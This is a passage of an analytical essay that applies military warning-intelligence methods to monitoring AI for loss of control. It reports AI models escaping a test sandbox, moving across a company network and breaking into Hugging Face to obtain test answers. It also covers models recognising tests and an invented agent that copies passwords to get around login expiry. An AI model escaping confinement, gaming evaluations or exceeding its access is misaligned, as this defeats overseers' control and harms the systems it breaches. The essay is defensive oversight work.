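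An individual model may conceal what it is doing, as an adversary would, but it may not have planned its actions in advance. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a hacking test. According to CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), the models found unknown software flaws and moved through OpenAI's network to a computer with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, probably had the test answers, and broke into its systems. An army spends weeks preparing an attack, but these models found each step while working on the test. A weekly meeting is too slow for such an event, although an automatic monitor might catch the early steps.

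People who monitor AI also have no past catastrophe from which to build an indicator list. Grabo's colleagues learned most from real crises. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist, and they relied on four closed-door expert discussions, interviews and two crisis simulations. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, drew 12 loss-of-control scenarios from 130 written works. If experts have read the same literature, their agreement on a list may not be independent evidence for it.

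Early Cold War analysts had a similar problem, since the Soviet attack on the West they were watching for never happened. They learned from smaller events, such as the invasion of Czechoslovakia. AI monitors can do the same by studying what the models did before they reached Hugging Face. This works only if a catastrophe would begin roughly the same way as the smaller incidents.

*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, an article on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that probably nobody could interpret such signs. Its example is OceanGate, which took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a carbon-fibre submersible fitted with sensors to monitor the hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors then showed a permanent change in the strain on the hull. The company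 made a few more deep dives without trouble, but in June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard. The article argues that nobody understood such hulls well enough to know which readings were dangerous, and that AI researchers know even less about how a model's goals will change as it becomes more intelligent.

OceanGate did not need a complete theory to treat a loud bang followed by a permanent change as a reason to stop. Its director of marine operations had refused in 2018 to authorise crewed tests until someone scanned the hull for flaws. In *Something Mysterious Is Happening*, Tkeshelashvili (2026) similarly considers it responsible to monitor behaviour that researchers cannot fully explain. The lack of a theory is a stronger objection to relying on reassuring signs, because developers cannot know whether good behaviour in today's models will continue in more capable ones.

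AI developers have a major advantage over military analysts because they can repeat events under different conditions. A developer can run the same model on the same task hundreds of times, change one detail and inspect some of what happens inside the model. Military analysts could not rerun Egypt's actions in the first week of October. If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs, 300 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. AISI replayed the Mythos 5 incident to test an innocent explanation.

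Reruns are less useful if the model recognises them as tests. Developers can also damage their own indicators through training, as Google did when it accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts. An army may learn what its enemy is watching, but the enemy does not train that army and so cannot damage its own indicators in this way.

Military analysts often felt pressure to support their government's policy. In AI, the main pressure is commercial, because the company that looks for danger often also sells the product. CNAS notes that leading American companies are projected to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and are racing to win customers. Zeira had no such commercial interest when he made his mistaken estimate in 1973. Companies also have reasons to avoid a disaster, and competition gives each a reason to publicise its rivals' failures, but only the failures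 it knows about.

The first premise therefore holds for weighing evidence. It is much weaker for indicator lists, because nobody knows how often the listed behaviours would come before a catastrophe.

### Whether the evidence was there

*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) describes a paradox drawn from Betts's work: accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a significant intelligence failure, yet such failures are inevitable. With hindsight, the first claim is almost bound to hold, so it supports the second less than it seems to. If an agency receives 10,000 reports a month and one in a thousand happens to fit any given attack, a historian will find about ten "signals" even if the agency had no real information.

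The amount of evidence varied in earlier cases. Israel had plenty in 1973 and 2023, whereas the Americans in 1941 did not know where the Japanese carriers were. Failing to collect evidence and failing to heed it are also connected. In the introduction to her book, Grabo lists recurring errors, including a failure to take unlikely but very dangerous threats seriously, and she describes inadequate intelligence collection on those threats as a consequence. Agencies that think a threat is unlikely do not look for it, and then have little evidence that might change their minds.

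For AI developers, the second premise is probably true. CNAS writes that OpenAI apparently did not know its models had reached Hugging Face until about a week later, when Hugging Face described the attack publicly. Easterly writes that the agents took more than 17,000 actions. Since the breakout started on OpenAI's own network, the company probably had some record of it that nobody had examined.

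Governments and the public often learn about serious AI incidents only when a company chooses to disclose them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told CNAS's readers that the public record is likely to be incomplete because companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than ones that stay inside their own systems. Better analysis would not give governments the missing reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would require companies to disclose significant incidents, which would probably help governments more than any change in how analysts reason.

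### Whether the remedies help

Betts is the main critic of the third premise. His *Analysis, War, and Decision* argued that reorganisation cannot prevent intelligence failures. CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of one of his later books, agrees with his criticism of people who think better analytic procedures can prevent failures. The review also reports his doubts about centres that combine intelligence from several agencies, which can reduce competition between analysts and create new barriers to sharing. Easterly's council would carry the same risk if its members had to agree on one assessment each week.

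AI developers would also be borrowing from a field that has not settled its own methods. Proctor found surprisingly little agreement among American intelligence agencies on what warning is, and no theory of how to practise it. The experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) were discouraging. The House Intelligence Committee says that agencies have procedures for studying their failures but do less to compare the cases they got right, so they may not know which of their habits work.

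O'Neill (2026), a retired CIA official, argues in *The Danger of Preparing for the Last Surprise* that the lessons of one surprise can become the assumptions behind the next. Israel studied the surprise attack of 1973 for 50 years, but its reforms did not prevent the one in 2023. Similarly, an AI developer that prepared only for another Hugging Face incident might watch network connections closely and miss a model that did harm through the people who trusted it.

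A developer might reasonably adopt these remedies just to catch a few more problems, although the objections would be decisive if the remedies had to prevent every surprise. To test whether a remedy helps, the developer could train some models to misbehave in known ways, mix their records with ordinary ones, and give the mixture to two groups of reviewers, only one of which used the remedy. In a few weeks, the reviewers could judge hundreds of cases with known answers, far more than there were major attacks in the Watch Committee's 25 years. This would be a better test than warning analysts have ever had, though it would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody had thought to train.

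The third premise has the weakest support of the four until someone runs such experiments. The case for the remedies rests mostly on experience, including the experience of people who helped invent them.

### What false alarms would cost

Lawson objects to the fourth premise. He recalls that American security experts in the late 1990s worried about cyberattacks and about terrorists with biological weapons. Winn Schwartau, a security writer, had warned in 1991 of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried and failed to use biological weapons, which proved very hard to make and spread. Lawson thinks such exotic threats distracted officials from al-Qaeda, and that warnings about AI are now a similar distraction. In *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), he adds that predictions of a cyber catastrophe have followed the same pattern for 30 years.

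Lawson is right that false alarms use up attention as well as money. He shows that officials worried about the wrong things, but not that they would otherwise have stopped the attacks. They took too few precautions even against the al-Qaeda threat they did believe in. His argument also works better against imagined scenarios than against specific anomalies, because people can usually find out within days why an agent copied a particular file, but can argue for years about whether a cyber catastrophe is coming.

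Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue the opposite, that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. This may justify spending money on monitoring, but how a company should respond to any one sign depends on the cost of the response. Suppose that halting an AI system costs $2 million a day and would prevent an incident costing $200 million. A one-day halt is then worthwhile if the chance of the incident is above 1 per cent, and a 90-day halt if it is above 90 per cent.

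A long halt could also help a less careful competitor, and it would delay any benefits from the system. The fourth premise is therefore reasonable for small, reversible responses and doubtful for large ones. If an incident could kill many people or become irreversible, the same calculation would justify much longer halts even when the incident was much less likely.

### Five practices applied to one anomaly

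The premises are strong enough to justify borrowing a few habits from military warning intelligence that take little effort. The following invented example shows how five of them could work together. A company lets an AI agent maintain its software. On 3 March an engineer asks the agent to delete some old files, and notices that before deleting them it copied a file of passwords into a shared folder.

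The first practice is to keep a dated log of anomalies. The engineer records what the agent did and when, the model version and the task. The log also includes the company's own changes, as Grabo recommended for governments. One entry is for 24 February, when the security team made logins expire after an hour instead of a day. On 17 March, another team reports that the agent copied passwords on 26 February. The log is ordered by when events happened, so reviewers can see that the earliest known case came two days after the login change.

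Grabo's experience supports such a log, and so does the CIA's 1969 trial, in which written lists showed why analysts disagreed. Neither proves that logs lead to better predictions. If staff reported 50 anomalies a day and each took ten minutes to record, the log would occupy one person full time. Anthropic and AISI have searched large collections of transcripts, but after they had learned from serious incidents what to look for. The public AI Incident Database records known incidents, not minor anomalies inside companies.

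The second practice is a register in which anyone who offers an innocent explanation has to write down what it predicts. On 3 March the reviewers decide that the agent was probably making a backup before deleting files. They write that, if so, it should copy passwords only when it is about to delete something. They give this explanation a 90 per cent chance of being right, and a 10 per cent chance that the agent was trying to keep its access.

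The report of 17 March contradicts the prediction, because on 26 February the agent was fixing a fault and deleted nothing. The reviewers judge that such a contradiction would occur in 5 per cent of cases if the agent were making backups and in 70 per cent if it were trying to keep access. The likelihood ratio is therefore 14, which raises the chance that it was trying to keep access from 10 to about 61 per cent. Without the register, someone could have kept the backup explanation by saying that the agent also makes backups when fixing faults.

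The best support for this practice is the reasoning behind it, which is that an explanation cannot be proved wrong if it predicts nothing. AISI's researchers came close to using the practice when they replayed the Mythos 5 incident. As a related check, the House Intelligence Committee recommends asking how analysts would have read the same reports about another country. In the invented case, reviewers could ask whether they would have accepted the backup explanation from a human contractor. Keeping the register takes time, and busy staff may fill it with predictions too vague to test.

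The third practice is to list separately what the company could not observe. In this case, the company began recording file copies only on 20 February, and it has no records for the quarter of the agent's sessions that run on a supplier's computers. The reviewers therefore know of two cases since 20 February, but they cannot rule out that the agent copied passwords before the logins changed. The timing that made the new login rule look suspicious is weaker evidence than it seemed, because the company had recorded file copies for only four days before the change.

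Israel's leaders would have benefited from such a list of monitoring gaps in October 1973, when they did not know that the listening devices were switched off. Easterly's proposed council would record "key gaps in what we know" every week, and CNAS has proposed that incident reports cover how developers monitor their models. Writing the list takes little effort, but it could show a hacker or a misbehaving model where nobody is watching, so the company should keep it out of the agent's reach and training data.

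The fourth practice is to publish the minority view. On 18 March, five of the seven reviewers conclude that the agent saves passwords to finish long tasks after its login expires. The other two suspect that it saves them to keep access after its task is over. The company publishes both opinions, without details that would help an attacker, and names an observation that would help decide between them. If the majority is right, the agent should rarely copy passwords when its login will outlast the task.

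The company then runs 100 long tasks with harmless passwords. The agent copies the passwords in 21 of the 50 runs with one-hour logins and in 1 of the 50 with day-long logins. Day-long logins expire too, so an agent that wanted lasting access would have had a reason to copy the passwords in both sets of runs. The result therefore strongly favours the majority. The minority can still object that the agent may have recognised the passwords as fake, and the company records that doubt with the result.

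The historical record only partly supports publishing dissents, because nobody knows how often dissenting minorities are right. A company could calculate that rate for its own reviewers after a year or two, because it can settle many disputes by rerunning the model. The nearest current example is METR's published disagreement with Anthropic's August risk report, although METR is an outside evaluator, not a minority within the company. CNAS quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" internally. Readers cannot check that remark, but a published dissent could include its evidence. Publishing dissents may worry investors and lawyers, and reviewers who expect their words to appear in court may write less frankly.

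The fifth practice is to agree in advance on responses to ambiguous evidence, as Wohlstetter advised. The company has decided that if an agent copies passwords without permission, staff will change them within an hour, whatever the explanation. After a second case, the agent will work only under supervision until reviewers finish a test. Staff therefore change the passwords on 3 March, although nearly everyone believes the agent was only making a backup. On 17 March they put the agent under supervision.

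Warning specialists have long recommended such plans, but there is little direct evidence of how well they work. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* calls for emergency protocols, and Gruetzemacher (2026) complains in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the literature deals almost exclusively with alignment and prevention. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say their method lets managers prepare scripted responses, but they leave concrete measures to later publications. In an interview with the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma said the warning levels should help policymakers recognise when to pause.

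Lawson cites an Axios report that AI companies are running exercises on "the day after" a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. These exercises prepare them for an event that everybody would recognise, rather than for an ambiguous sign such as a copied password file, which might mean nothing. Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research is closer to the fifth practice, because it can apply before the company has observed the speed-up.

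Automatic responses could also discourage reporting, because engineers may not make a second report if they know it will interrupt their work. This is a reason to keep the first responses small. In the invented case, supervision slows the company's work for three days. The reviewers then give the agent an approved way to renew its login and let it work alone again. They do not record the anomaly as harmless, because the agent bypassed a security limit to finish its work. They also add a prediction to the register that the copying will now stop.
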